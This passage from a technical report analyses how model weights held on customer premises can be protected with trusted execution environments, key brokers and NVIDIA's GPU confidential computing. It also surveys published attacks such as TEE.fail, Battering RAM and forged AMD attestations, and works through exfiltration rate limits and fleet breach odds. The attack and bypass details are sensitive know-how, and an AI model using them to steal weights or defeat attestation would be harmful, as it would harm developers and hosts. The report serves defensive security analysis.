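A bigger problem is that an ordinary broker on the customer's site gives the customer's administrators access to the service meant to keep the weights from them. The developer could run the broker inside a TEE, with measured software that accepts only policies the developer has signed. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that RAND's two highest security levels effectively require the key service to run inside a TEE.

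Their version is stricter, because the key never leaves the TEE where it was created. Taken literally, this would give every server a different key and its own terabyte-sized encrypted copy of the weights. A fleet needs a looser rule that lets one protected broker pass the key to other machines that have proved their state.

Some current TEEs have no permanent storage, so a protected broker running in one has to keep the key in protected memory and loses it if the power fails. At an air-gapped site, somebody would then have to carry the broker's evidence out to the developer and bring back a newly wrapped key, so the nonce would need to stay valid for days instead of minutes. Two brokers on separate power supplies would make such trips rare. The developer could also wrap the key for a permanent device key in the broker, but this would have the weaknesses of static wrapping.

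Running the broker in a TEE at the customer's site adds little risk of theft if the broker holds only that customer's key. Each of the site's 64 servers already has the same key in a similar TEE, so a customer who can break into the broker could break into a server instead. However, the developer loses the power to refuse key requests, because the on-site broker will keep approving servers under the last policy it received. The developer can limit this only by giving the policy an expiry date.

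The developer should therefore run the broker for connected sites, with copies in several places, and install a protected broker only at sites that can't connect. A broker that the customer administers in the ordinary way is the simplest to install, but it is hard to justify for secret weights.

### What NVIDIA's threat model excludes

NVIDIA says that its architecture protects against administrators who try to read the CVM's memory, take unencrypted weights from a disk, extract keys from the places where virtual machines usually store them, or attach debugging tools. It excludes the following:

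| Excluded danger | Who mainly suffers |
|---|---|
| A malicious guest image from the developer | The customer |
| An application that logs prompts and answers | The customer |
| A bug in the inference software inside the CVM | Both |
| A corrupt or compromised administrator of the verifier or broker | Mainly the developer |
| Side channels, which reveal secrets through clues such as timing | Both |
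| Physical attacks on the hardware | Both |
| An operator who switches off the power or blocks the network | Both |

Some of these exclusions are unavoidable. For example, encryption cannot force an operator to keep a server switched on. But the customer can reduce the danger from a malicious image by having somebody inspect it, and the developer can reduce the number of bugs by keeping the software small.

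Bugs in the inference software deserve particular attention because an attacker can exploit them without access to the host. The software accepts text from anyone with permission to use the model, and a flaw in how it processes a request could let a user run their own code inside the CVM, where the weights are already decrypted.

Excluding physical attacks is the most serious gap for a developer sending weights to a customer, because the customer has the servers in its own building. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that RAND wants the TEE to withstand physical attacks at SL4 and above, so a developer relying on this architecture alone can't claim to meet those levels.

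## Protecting the weights once they are decrypted

Once the CVM has the model key, it decrypts the weights, which stay in plaintext inside the server while the model runs. They pass through the CPU's memory and the link to the GPUs, then remain in GPU memory. While answering a prompt, the GPUs also exchange intermediate results over separate links. NVIDIA protects these four places differently, and the protection depends on whether the chip's generation is Hopper (the H100 and H200), Blackwell (the B200, B300 and others) or Rubin, the newest.

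### Between the CPU and the GPU

The CPU encrypts the CVM's memory, so neither the host's administrator nor the GPU can read it. The CVM therefore encrypts the weights with AES-GCM, using a key it agreed with the GPU at start-up, and puts the ciphertext in a bounce buffer, an area of ordinary memory that both can reach. The GPU copies the ciphertext from there and decrypts it inside its own protected memory. Anyone who reads the buffer from the host, or uses a probe to record traffic on PCIe, the standard connection between the CPU and GPU, gets only ciphertext. The CVM and GPU also count messages, so the receiver rejects a recorded message if somebody sends it again, as Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) explain in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*.

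The weights reach the server encrypted under K, and sending them to the GPU in that form would avoid decrypting and re-encrypting them on the server. *PipeLLM* (2024) discusses a similar shortcut, in which the server keeps one encrypted copy of data that it often sends to the GPU and reuses it. Reusing the copy would let an observer tell when the same data crossed the link twice, and the observer might be able to replay it. Future GPUs could perhaps support safe reuse with dedicated hardware.

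Blackwell GPUs can in principle encrypt the link in hardware and read the CVM's memory directly, which removes the bounce buffer, but the CPU, the firmware and any switch on the link must also support this. Nertney and Mandakolathur described this approach as a future option in 2025, and *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026), a study of Blackwell servers, still left it for later work.

### In GPU memory

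The H100 protects its memory with access control rather than encryption, so the decrypted weights are held there in plaintext. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, a paper by researchers at IBM and Ohio State University, reports that a firewall stops the host from reading a protected region, which can cover about 90 per cent of the memory. The memory chips share a package with the processor, so an attacker would have to open the package to read them directly. NVIDIA's threat model excludes that attack.

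Published accounts disagree about how Blackwell GPUs protect weights in memory. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, write that the weights stay encrypted, while Yin and Wang write that a firewall protects them, as on Hopper. Yin and Wang are probably right about the large data-centre chips, because Asad and Grunseid measured speed and took the security claims as given. NVIDIA (2025), in its August release notes, also mentions encrypted memory only for the RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell card whose memory chips sit outside the processor's package.

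### Between GPUs

The one-terabyte model in the example needs all eight GPUs in a server, and NVIDIA's GPUs exchange data over a fast connection called NVLink. Most of this traffic is intermediate results, which reveal more about the customer's prompts than about the weights. But an attacker who recorded enough of a layer's inputs and outputs might work out some of its weights. Some loading software also copies weights between GPUs.

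Hopper has a mode that gives all eight GPUs to one CVM, but it leaves NVLink unencrypted. Blackwell has dedicated hardware to encrypt this traffic, but as of NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes, each CVM could still use only one Blackwell GPU. A user later confirmed in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* that eight B200s were working together with encrypted links.

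Rubin extends protection from one server to a rack. NVIDIA says its confidential computing covers the whole Vera Rubin NVL72, which has 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, and VentureBeat reports that the system encrypts every bus. Both accounts describe the product as announced, whereas outside researchers have tested Hopper and Blackwell.

| | Hopper, one GPU | Hopper, eight GPUs | Blackwell data-centre GPUs | Rubin NVL72, as announced |
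|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPU memory | Encrypted | Encrypted | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| CPU–GPU link | Encrypted | Encrypted | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| GPU memory | Access control only | Access control only | Probably access control only | Unclear |
| GPU–GPU links | Not in use | **Unencrypted** | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| GPUs in one protected environment | 1 | 8 | Up to 8 | 72 |

Eight H100s have 640 GB of memory in total, too little for the example model. Eight B200s have 1,464 GB of usable memory, which leaves 464 GB for prompts and working data. A model too large for one server is harder to protect on these two GPU generations. NVIDIA's operations guide (2025) lists direct transfers between a GPU and a network card as unsupported in protected mode, so traffic between servers has to go through the CPU at both ends.

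Yin and Wang divided a B300 server among several CVMs, in groups of one, two, four or eight GPUs. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for its container software are stricter and require a CVM that uses more than one GPU to have all the GPUs on its host, as it would on the example's servers anyway. Yin and Wang also found that attestation on the B300 doesn't cover the program that configures the NVLink switches. The host runs this program, and the CVM can't get signed evidence of what it is or how it has routed the traffic. The broker therefore has to rely on encryption, which should keep any misrouted data unreadable.

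### TPUs, Trainium and AMD

Developers also use other chips. Anthropic runs its models on Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium as well as on NVIDIA's GPUs, notes elsiejang1, in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, a survey from around the start of 2026. It found that only NVIDIA offered confidential computing on the accelerator itself:

| Accelerator | Support |
|---|---|
| Google TPU | None on the chip, as a Google representative confirmed in October 2025. The seventh generation has secure boot and a root of trust. |
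| Amazon Trainium | No on-chip memory encryption. AWS's Nitro system isolates the machine and can attest to software on the CPU. |
| AMD Instinct | An encrypted link to a protected CPU, but no protected environment on the GPU. |

The survey marks down TPUs and Trainium for not encrypting their memory, but the H100 doesn't either. It would be fairer to compare chips on whether they block the host from their memory, encrypt the link and sign evidence about themselves. NVIDIA's GPUs do all three. On the others, a developer has to rely on the cloud company's own isolation, or on the fallback that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, in which a protected CPU controls an ordinary accelerator, though they concede that this isn't fully secure. A developer that wants to keep the operator out therefore has to restrict its model to NVIDIA's hardware for now, even if it has cheaper capacity elsewhere.

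### What outside researchers could check

NVIDIA publishes the source code for its kernel driver, but not for the GPU's firmware or the software that applications use to launch work. The IBM and Ohio State team therefore pieced the design together from patents, talks and experiments. They altered the open driver to record what it sent to a single H100, and intercepted calls to the encryption library.

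The team tried reading all 4.2 million addresses through which the host can normally reach the GPU's control registers. With protection on, 99.78 per cent returned zero, but 1,042 still returned values, and NVIDIA has not documented what all of those addresses do.

The driver encrypts the contents of its commands to the GPU's management processor but leaves the queue's metadata in plaintext. This metadata includes sequence numbers, the length of each command and a table of memory addresses. The table's first entry is its own address, so an attacker on the host can find it by scanning memory for a location that contains its own address. The length of a command can then indicate its type. Transfers of 4,096 bytes also took visibly longer than transfers of 256 bytes or less, so timing reveals something about size. One of the GPU's security processors can decrypt but not encrypt, so an attacker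 can read and alter the signals it sends back to the driver.

None of these leaks exposes the weights. An attacker could learn when a server is loading a model or how busy it is, and could probably crash it, but an operator can already stop the server by switching it off. It is more worrying that the team had to guess so much. NVIDIA's patents and one of its talks name different components as the source of attestation reports. In a follow-up presentation, *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) concluded that the proprietary parts still hinder security analysis. Their failure to reach the weights is some evidence that the design is secure, but a serious flaw would most likely be in the firmware, which they could not inspect. A developer with enough bargaining power should ask NVIDIA for a confidential firmware review.

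### The cost of serving

NVIDIA claims that protected models run at up to 98 per cent of their normal speed. Only two of the fourteen settings in its own results reached this figure, and the average loss of speed across all settings was 3.9 per cent.

| Measured by | Hardware | Model and software | Load | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | B300 server | Qwen3.5-397B, patched SGLang | 4 to 256 requests at once | 1.0–7.5% |
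| Asad and Grunseid | Four B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters), patched SGLang | Mostly long answers | About 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | The same | Mostly long answers | 2.8–3.6% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Qwen3-8B, standard SGLang | Unfavourable settings | 35–39% |
| Yin and Wang | B300 server | Several models, vLLM | Various, one run each | 13–27% |

SGLang, like vLLM, is a popular program for running models. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, and Yin and Wang for Phala. Their figures are independent of NVIDIA, but both companies are in the confidential-computing business, so they have a stake in the results.

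The results differ so much mainly because of software. Protection barely affects the GPU's arithmetic. Yin and Wang measured large matrix multiplications at 99.8 per cent of normal speed. The delays come from communication. Asad and Grunseid found that sending the GPU one instruction took 3.45 microseconds normally and 15.7 with protection. They simulated one step of text generation for a batch of eight requests, which took 181 instructions, and protection increased the time from 2,644 to 6,358 microseconds. When they recorded the whole step in advance, so that the CPU could start it with a single instruction, protection added less than 4 per cent. Slower sending of instructions explains only about 2,200 of the 3,700 microseconds that protection added to the unrecorded step, so other communication delays must contribute too.

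Yin and Wang traced much of the performance loss they measured to vLLM copying results while it prepares the next step. Protected copies must run one at a time, so this overlap adds time. Switching the feature off recovered 57 per cent of the loss. The percentage loss is larger on faster GPUs because the fixed delays take up a larger share of each step. The same software lost about 10 per cent on an RTX PRO 6000 and 26 per cent on a B300.

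A developer can reasonably plan for a loss of about 5 per cent if it tunes the software. Across the example's 1,280 servers, that equals the output of 64 servers, or one site. A 27 per cent loss with untuned software would equal the output of 346 servers. Fine-tuning inside the TEE would probably cause a larger loss than 5 per cent, because Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of 10 to 13 per cent when training on eight B200s.

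### The cost of loading

Protection slows the link to the GPU much more than it slows serving. On the B300, Yin and Wang found that the link fell from 55 to 11 GB per second with one stream of work, but reached 34 GB per second with several separate processes. In Asad and Grunseid's tests on the B200, the link reached about 10 GB per second because the encryption for each GPU runs on a single CPU core.

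Each GPU in the example has to receive 125 GB:

125 GB ÷ 10 GB/s = 12.5 seconds

If all eight load in parallel, the whole terabyte takes the same time, compared with about 2.3 seconds at the unprotected speed. The difference hardly matters for a server that restarts once a month, and reading and decrypting the files will take far longer.

Poor loading software can waste much more time. On Yin and Wang's B300, OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter open model took 287 seconds to load with the standard loader and 8.4 seconds with one they designed for protected mode. Both runs had protection on, so the 34-fold difference comes from the loader rather than from protection itself. Loading matters most on servers that keep switching between models, where *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025) attributes most of the lost throughput to loading.

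### The software inside the boundary

None of this protects the weights from a bug in the serving software. For example, loading data in Python's pickle format can run code contained in that data, so a server that accepts pickled data from users lets them run their own code in the same environment as the decrypted weights. At a customer's site, the attacker may be the customer, who can send any number of malicious requests without anyone outside noticing.

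Ordinary maintenance features can also leak weights. A crash report may copy memory to disk, and a debugging log may record parts of a layer. The developer should disable both, or encrypt their output inside the CVM. An intruder in the developer's build system could do more damage by adding an export function to the image before the developer signs it, because the image would then pass attestation at every site.

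For SL4, RAND wants the TEE to run only audited code that can output the model's response but not the weights, the key or any intermediate values. This is hard with large, fast-changing programs like vLLM and SGLang. The patches that make protected serving fast also add code to audit, and each one changes the image's measurement.

Side channels threaten the model key much more than the weights. A side channel that leaked one bit per second would expose the 256-bit key in just over four minutes, but would take about 250,000 years to expose the terabyte of weights. A small start-up program should therefore decrypt the weights and erase the key before the serving software accepts its first request.

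Even after the key is erased, an intruder in the running CVM could get a new attestation from the hardware and use it to request the key again. The measurements would still match the broker's policy, because they record what the CVM loaded at start-up, not what has happened since. Intel's CPUs have measurement registers that software can add to but not reset. If the start-up program adds an entry as soon as it has the key, later attestations will no longer match the policy.

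In full protected mode, NVIDIA also tries to limit side channels by disabling the GPU's performance counters, which could reveal what a program is doing. Developers can use the counters in a special debugging mode, but a GPU in that mode fails attestation, so engineers have to diagnose slow performance on machines without secret weights.

### Copying a model through its answers

Encrypting the weights cannot stop a customer from imitating a model by collecting its answers and training another model on them, a method called distillation. If each server produces 10,000 tokens per second, a site with 64 servers can generate about 55 billion tokens of training text a day. The imitation will usually be weaker than the original, and the customer still has to pay for the training.

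Some outputs reveal more than others. To choose the next token, a model multiplies a list of d internal numbers, h, by its final layer, W, which gives a score for each of the V tokens in its vocabulary:

z = W h

V is usually much larger than d, so the scores for different prompts are all combinations of the same d columns of W. Anyone who collects a little over d complete sets of scores can calculate d and recover W up to an unknown mixing of its columns. With a vocabulary of 100,000 and d = 16,000, W has 1.6 billion numbers, or 0.16 per cent of the example model. That isn't enough to run the model, and the developer can avoid the leak by returning only text.

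Distillation is harder to detect at a customer's site. A developer that serves its model over the internet can look for accounts that send suspicious prompts, but here the system deliberately hides the prompts from the developer. If the customer agrees, the image could contain a detector that reports only a daily count of suspicious requests. Otherwise the developer has to rely on the contract and on usage limits enforced inside the CVM.

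### Limiting how fast data can leave

A cap on outgoing traffic makes use of the difference in size between weights and answers. At 1 MB per second, as in the earlier example, a terabyte takes about 11.6 days to leave. But that figure assumes one server and a complete copy. Every server at a site holds the same weights, so an intruder who controls all 64 can send a different part from each:

| What leaves | Size | One server at 1 MB/s | 64 servers at 1 MB/s each |
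|---|---|---|---|
| Complete copy | 1 TB | 11.6 days | 4.3 hours |
| Copy compressed to 4 bits per weight | 500 GB | 5.8 days | 2.2 hours |
| One tenth of the weights | 100 GB | 28 hours | 26 minutes |
| Changes from a version the thief already has, at 1% of full size | 10 GB | 2.8 hours | 2.6 minutes |
| Model key | 32 bytes | Immediate | Immediate |

Compression to 4 bits usually reduces a model's ability only slightly, so a thief would probably accept a compressed copy. A partial copy is less useful by itself, but a thief with enough computing power might retrain the missing parts. Stealing a small update is the most efficient, because a thief who already has version 7 needs only the differences to reconstruct version 8.

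At about 4 bytes per token, a server that produces 10,000 tokens per second sends only 40 KB of text per second. If each server is capped at 50 KB per second, a full copy of the weights would take 231 days to send from one server but 3.6 days from all 64. The developer can respond by setting a lower cap for the site as a whole, but setting it much lower would slow down legitimate answers.

The location of the cap matters as much as its size. A limiter on the site's network works against outside hackers, but a dishonest customer can remove it. A limiter inside the CVM is out of the customer's reach, but an intruder who takes over the CVM's operating system can switch it off. The developer could instead supply a separate sealed device containing the limiter and have the CVM encrypt all its traffic so that only the device can read it. But an intruder who controls the CVM could skip that encryption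 and send the weights straight to the host. So a cap at a customer's site can slow a thief who has only partly broken in, but it can't guarantee the 11.6 days.

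## How the hardware root of trust fails

Encryption and attestation protect the weights at a customer's site only if four things are true of the hardware there:

1. The operator cannot read or alter protected memory.
2. Nobody can extract a chip's private key.
3. The chip runs only firmware that its manufacturer signed.
4. A valid attestation comes from a genuine machine with its protections switched on.

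Researchers have found exceptions to each of these on server processors from Intel, AMD or both. The attacks target Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, which protect CVMs, and Intel's older SGX, which protects single programs.

### Reading protected memory

On current servers, the CPU's encryption of a CVM's memory is deterministic. If k is the memory key, a the address and P the data, the ciphertext is

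C = E(k, a, P)

so writing the same data to the same address twice gives the same ciphertext. Somebody who records the traffic between the processor and the memory can see when a value recurs. Where only a few values are possible, they can compile a dictionary that translates ciphertext back into data.

In 2020, Lee, Jung and colleagues showed in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* that an attacker with physical access could learn a protected program's secrets by recording which memory addresses it used. They put the cost of the setup at about $170,000. In the autumn of 2025, academic teams published three much cheaper attacks, each using an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot.

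The WireTap attack, from Georgia Tech and Purdue, records traffic on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. It extracts cryptographic keys from SGX, according to *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness* (Underhill, 2025).

Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, also works on DDR4 but interferes with the traffic instead of just recording it. The interposer redirects the processor's requests to other parts of memory, and Intel acknowledges that this lets an attacker read and write memory that SGX protects. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the attack also defeats SEV-SNP and that the researchers can leave the interposer inactive until they flip a switch, so a check at start-up won't find it. KU Leuven says the interposer costs less than 50 euros.

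The third attack, which Chuang, Seto and colleagues describe in *TEE.fail*, reaches the DDR5 memory in current servers. They built their interposer setup from second-hand equipment for under $1,000. They also needed physical access and control of the server's operating system, both of which a site operator has. They tested fifth-generation Intel Xeon and AMD Zen 5 processors, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) adds the fourth-generation Xeon and the Xeon 6 to the list. AMD's newest processors hide a CVM's ciphertext from the host's software, but not from somebody recording the memory traffic. Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from a standard encryption library running inside a CVM on one of these processors.

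The thief would try to use a recording to recover a key, because a 16-byte block of weights has too many possible values for a dictionary to reveal the weights directly. One of the TEE.fail experiments resembled the example fleet. Secret, a blockchain network, gives all its validating servers the same master key. Chuang and colleagues extracted one server's private key from its TEE and used it to obtain the network's master key. In session wrapping, the CVM likewise unwraps K with a private key in its memory. That private key exists for only a few minutes, but the operator can restart the server and try again.

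Other attacks on memory threaten the data owner. The security blog Unmitigated Risk lists TDXRay, a 2026 attack that reconstructs users' prompts word for word from Intel confidential virtual machines by watching how the software uses the processor's cache. The attack does not break encryption or target the weights.

None of the three interposers reaches the GPU's memory, because the memory chips share a package with the GPU. The CPU is the easier target because its memory modules plug into slots.

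### Extracting a chip's key

On Intel's processors, TEE.fail recovers the key that a machine's attestations depend on. Chuang and colleagues extracted it from a server whose attestation status was UpToDate, Intel's label for a machine with all its security updates, and could then sign any SGX or TDX statement. They also forged a TDX attestation with nonsensical measurements, and it passed at Intel's highest trust level. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an engineer who builds blockchain systems on TEEs, says the attack takes about 15 minutes, compared with under 45 for WireTap.

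*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) explains that Intel's design keeps the attestation key in main memory, where an interposer can expose it. AMD's key is harder to reach with an interposer because a separate processor inside the chip signs the attestations.

But AMD's key has failed in another way. AMD calculates each chip's attestation key from a secret that depends on the firmware version. In simplified form, the secrets make a chain in which each is the hash of the next one up:

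s(v) = H(s(v + 1))

A root secret in the chip's fuses starts a chain of hashes that produces a secret for each firmware version. Firmware at version 5 can calculate the secrets for versions 4 and below, but not for version 6, because nobody can reverse the hash. A break in old firmware therefore shouldn't allow anyone to forge attestations from newer firmware. However, anyone who has the root secret can calculate the secrets for every version.

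Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the root secret from EPYC Milan, AMD's first generation of processors with SEV-SNP. With it, they could forge attestations for any firmware version, including versions AMD had not released. An earlier attack had obtained the same secret by physically disturbing the chip's power supply. Shen and Qin's attack used only software and required replacing the server's firmware, which an administrator can do remotely.

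The attack has two parts. AMD issued a security brief on the first in May 2026. It replied that its internal expert "doesn't believe any action is necessary" on the second, because the attack depends on a flaw that AMD had already disclosed. This argument is weak because the earlier flaw is in read-only code that AMD cannot change, and an operator can always reinstall the old firmware that exposes it. Shen and Qin found that the two AMD processor generations after Milan have an extra check that blocks the first part. A developer should therefore refuse to enrol servers with Milan processors, however recent their firmware appears to be.

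### Bypassing firmware signatures

Microcode is a layer of instructions inside a processor that the manufacturer can update to fix faults. The processor should accept an update only if the manufacturer has signed it. In February 2025, after a report from Google, AMD announced that many of its processors checked these signatures incorrectly. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-56161* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, explains that a local administrator could load malicious microcode and so compromise the secrecy and integrity of a CVM under SEV-SNP. An attacker can exploit the flaw without opening the server, and the entry rates its severity 7.2 out of 10.

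Ubuntu's *CVE-2024-56161* lists the flaw as one of two known together as EntrySign, which affect five generations of AMD processors, Zen 1 to Zen 5. The repair has two stages. One firmware update lets remote parties use attestation to check whether a machine has the fix. The fix itself is in an update that each server's manufacturer supplies for the BIOS, the motherboard's start-up software. Supermicro's *AMD Security Bulletin AMD-SB-3019, February 2025* (2025), for example, lists the fixed BIOS version for each of the company's product lines.

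Attestation is supposed to handle a flaw by letting the developer raise the minimum firmware version in the release policy, so that the broker refuses unrepaired servers. On Milan, though, an attacker with the root secret can claim the repaired version while running the faulty one.

Shen and Qin list several more flaws of this kind in SEV-SNP from 2025 and 2026, including RMPocalypse, Fabricked and StackWarp. StackWarp lets a malicious host redirect a program inside a CVM, and AMD has issued updates for it.

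| Attack | Access needed | Equipment | Hardware | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | Physical | Under $1,000 | SGX with DDR4 | Attestation key |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Physical | Under €50 | SGX and SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Access to protected memory |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Physical, plus control of the operating system | Under $1,000 | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP with DDR5 | Attestation keys on Intel; a program's keys on AMD |
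| EntrySign (2025) | Administrator | None | AMD Zen 1 to Zen 5 | Ability to load malicious microcode |
| Shen and Qin (2026) | Administrator, including firmware | None | AMD EPYC Milan | Root secret behind the attestation keys |

### Passing attestation without protection

Suppose the operator of site 7 has extracted the attestation key from the CPU of one enrolled server. The operator can sign a false CPU statement containing the approved measurement, the right firmware version and their own public key. The server's eight GPUs are genuine and sign their statements normally. The request meets all eight conditions in the sample release policy, so the broker encrypts K for the operator and logs an ordinary restart.

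The GPU attestation doesn't prevent this attack, because the broker relies on the CPU attestation alone to verify that the approved driver controls the GPUs, and the operator has forged the CPU attestation.

Chuang and colleagues demonstrated the problem using dstack, a toolkit for running programs in Intel CVMs. They presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as if it were their own. They then ran two applications, a notebook server for programmers and a language model front end, without TEE protection while still passing NVIDIA's attestation. They did this with forged CPU evidence, without extracting a key from the GPU or finding a fault in its memory protection.

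A valid attestation can mislead even when nobody has stolen a key. Unmitigated Risk cites 2022 research in which machines with SGX vulnerabilities kept their trusted status for months after the flaws became public. During that time, a broker that relied on the manufacturer's verdict would have released keys to machines that attackers knew how to break.

### Why a larger fleet is easier to break

Every server in the example decrypts the same weights, so a thief has to break only one. If each of n servers has an independent chance p of a successful attack, the chance of at least one success is

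P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For the 1,280 servers in the example:

| Chance for each server | Chance of at least one breach |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 72% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 12% |
| 1 in 127,000 | 1% |

If each server had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being breached, a site with 64 servers would have a 6 per cent chance of at least one breach. Across all 20 sites of that size, the chance would be 72 per cent.

The formula assumes that servers fail independently, but servers of the same model share the same flaws. This can lower the calculated chance of a breach. If one flaw had a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking the entire fleet and nothing else could go wrong, the chance of a breach would be 0.1 per cent, not 72 per cent. But 1 in 1,000 is much too low for a shared flaw. Besides the interposer attacks, researchers published at least five software attacks on SEV-SNP in the 15 months to May 2026. Updates dealt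 with most of these, so the main risks are attacks made before each update and flaws that updates cannot fix.

Let q be the chance that somebody exploits a shared flaw before the developer responds. The total is then

P = 1 − (1 − q)(1 − p)ⁿ

With q at 5 per cent and p at 1 in 10,000, this gives about 16 per cent. Reducing the fleet to ten servers would lower it only to about 5 per cent, because the risk of a shared flaw does not depend on the number of servers.

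A hostile site operator makes the independent odds even less useful. They choose which server to attack and when, and can practise on the others. If an attempt worked only one time in ten, an operator who could try it on all 64 servers would almost certainly succeed. The number of operators then matters more than the number of servers. Suppose each of the 20 customers has a 2 per cent chance of being willing and able to attack, and that 90 per cent of those who try succeed:

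1 − (1 − 0.02 × 0.9)²⁰ ≈ 30%

With five customers instead of 20, it would be about 9 per cent, even if those five had all 1,280 servers. These inputs are guesses, but the comparison shows that a developer worried about hostile operators should limit how many organisations host the weights before it limits how many servers each one has.

*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reaches the same conclusion for blockchains. Adding operators makes a wrong result easier to detect, because one honest operator can expose it, but every operator who holds a secret is another who can leak it.

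### "Out of scope"

Intel and AMD both reply that their products were never meant to stop these physical attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) confirms the result and says AMD plans no mitigation, because SEV-SNP's published threat model excludes physical attacks. Intel points to a similar statement from 2021 and does not plan to list the WireTap and Battering RAM attacks in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Intel advises anyone relying on a platform to check its physical protection.

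The companies did state this limit in advance, and it is reasonable in a large cloud data centre. The cloud company guards the building, and the CVM protects the customer's data from its administrators and other customers. An outsider would have to get past the guards to install an interposer. The cloud company could carry out the attack itself, but it would need several employees to keep quiet and would risk its whole business.

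At a customer's site, the organisation that guards the building is also the one the developer wants to keep from copying the weights, so the guards would not keep the attacker out. Chuang and colleagues similarly criticise blockchain projects for using TEEs to avoid trusting operators, although the hardware depends on the operator for physical security. A veteran security specialist quoted by Wombatech (2025) called physical access "the entire point".

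The vendors' reply is fair as a description of the product, but it means the product is not designed for this use. A developer who encrypts weights for use on a customer's premises and relies on TDX or SEV-SNP alone is protected against the customer's ordinary administrators, disk thieves, and network attackers, but not against a customer willing to open a server to take the weights.

It is unclear how many customers would steal a model this way. The equipment is cheap, but using it takes skill, and a bank that stole a model would risk its licence and a ruinous lawsuit. A government that hosts the weights in its own sovereign cloud has the skill and little reason to fear a lawsuit. The developer should therefore base its decision on who the customer is, since a bank and an intelligence service can present the same attestation.

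### Remedies

#### Guarding the sites

The developer can make the customer's site more like a cloud data centre by putting the servers in a locked cage with cameras and guards the customer doesn't employ. Visitors to Google's data centres face armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical controls, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*.

The TEE.fail attack takes about 15 minutes, so an attacker could install the interposer, extract a key and remove the equipment between monthly inspections. The cage therefore needs constant monitoring. Keeping one guard on duty around the clock takes about five employees, so 20 sites would need about 100. Cameras and alarms that report to the developer would cost less, but somebody would still have to arrive within minutes of an alarm. Air-gapped sites could not send the alarm over an ordinary network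 connection.

Guards also cannot stop a government from legally ordering the operator to open the server cage. In a sovereign cloud, the guards are likely to answer to that government.

#### Lists of known devices

An attacker can buy a genuine server, extract its key at home and use it to impersonate a machine in a guarded data centre. Sakurai proposes that the organisation running a group of servers issue a certificate for each CPU's permanent identifier. The broker then checks that the CPU in the attestation has such a certificate. This check took about 5 milliseconds in tests on Intel's TEEs. The certificate covers the identifier rather than the attestation key because that key changes with every security update.

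Similar schemes already exist. AMD gives each registered cloud company an attestation key that identifies the company. Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements let any owner sign a statement about its machines. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* described the tools for this as unfinished, but Sakurai reports that Intel now ships them in its attestation software. In Proof of Cloud, a project by several blockchain companies, human witnesses confirm that a particular provider holds a particular machine.

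The example fleet's enrolment register already prevents an attacker from using a key extracted from a server outside the fleet. Intel's processors can reset their identity, so the developer can have each server reset at enrolment, which makes any key extracted during shipping useless. The developer should sign the register, because if each customer signed for its own machines, the certificates would only show that the customer vouched for itself.

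However, the register does not prevent attacks on the 64 machines it lists. Sakurai's threat model assumes that the attacker cannot physically reach those machines, but a hostile customer has them on its own premises. A Proof of Cloud witness can confirm where a server was on the day of the visit, but not what the customer did to it afterwards.

Lists also cannot stop someone from reading a listed machine's memory. According to an article carried by Wombatech, Meta said its protections for WhatsApp would stop TEE.fail attackers from impersonating its servers, but did not dispute that the attack could extract secrets from AMD's TEE.

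#### Tamper response

Unmitigated Risk describes the IBM 4758, a security processor from the late 1990s that erased its keys if anyone opened or drilled the case or exposed it to extreme temperatures. A similar enclosure around a server's CPU and memory would directly defend against interposers, because an attacker has to open the server to install one.

The secret behind a chip's attestation key is often stored in permanent fuses, which an alarm cannot erase, so the enclosure would need its own key in battery-backed memory. The developer could use that key to protect K₁ in the combined method, in which the broker supplies K₂ and the server needs both halves to recover K. Opening the enclosure would then erase the enclosure's key and make K₁ permanently unrecoverable. The security module holding that key has to be inside the enclosure with the CPU. If it were an ordinary chip elsewhere in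 the server, the operator could use it to unwrap K₁.

An eight-GPU server also produces more than ten kilowatts of heat and needs cables, cooling and regular repairs, so it is poorly suited to a sealed box. Enclosing only the CPU, its memory and the security module would be easier, but technicians could no longer replace a faulty memory module on site. False alarms would be tolerable, because if 1 per cent of the enclosures triggered by mistake each year, the developer would have to re-enrol only about 13 servers.

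Nobody appears to sell an eight-GPU server with such an enclosure. It also wouldn't protect against attacks like EntrySign, which don't require opening the case.

#### Memory encryption with integrity and freshness

The most direct repair would be better memory encryption. Integrity means that the processor detects altered data. Freshness means that it also detects old data that somebody has put back. If the processor increases a counter c with every write, it can compute

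C = E(k, a, c, P)

T = MAC(k′, a, c, C)

where k′ is a second key and T is an authentication tag that the processor checks when it reads the data back. Writing the same value twice now gives different ciphertexts, so a dictionary is useless. An attacker who alters the data, moves it or restores an old version produces a tag that doesn't match.

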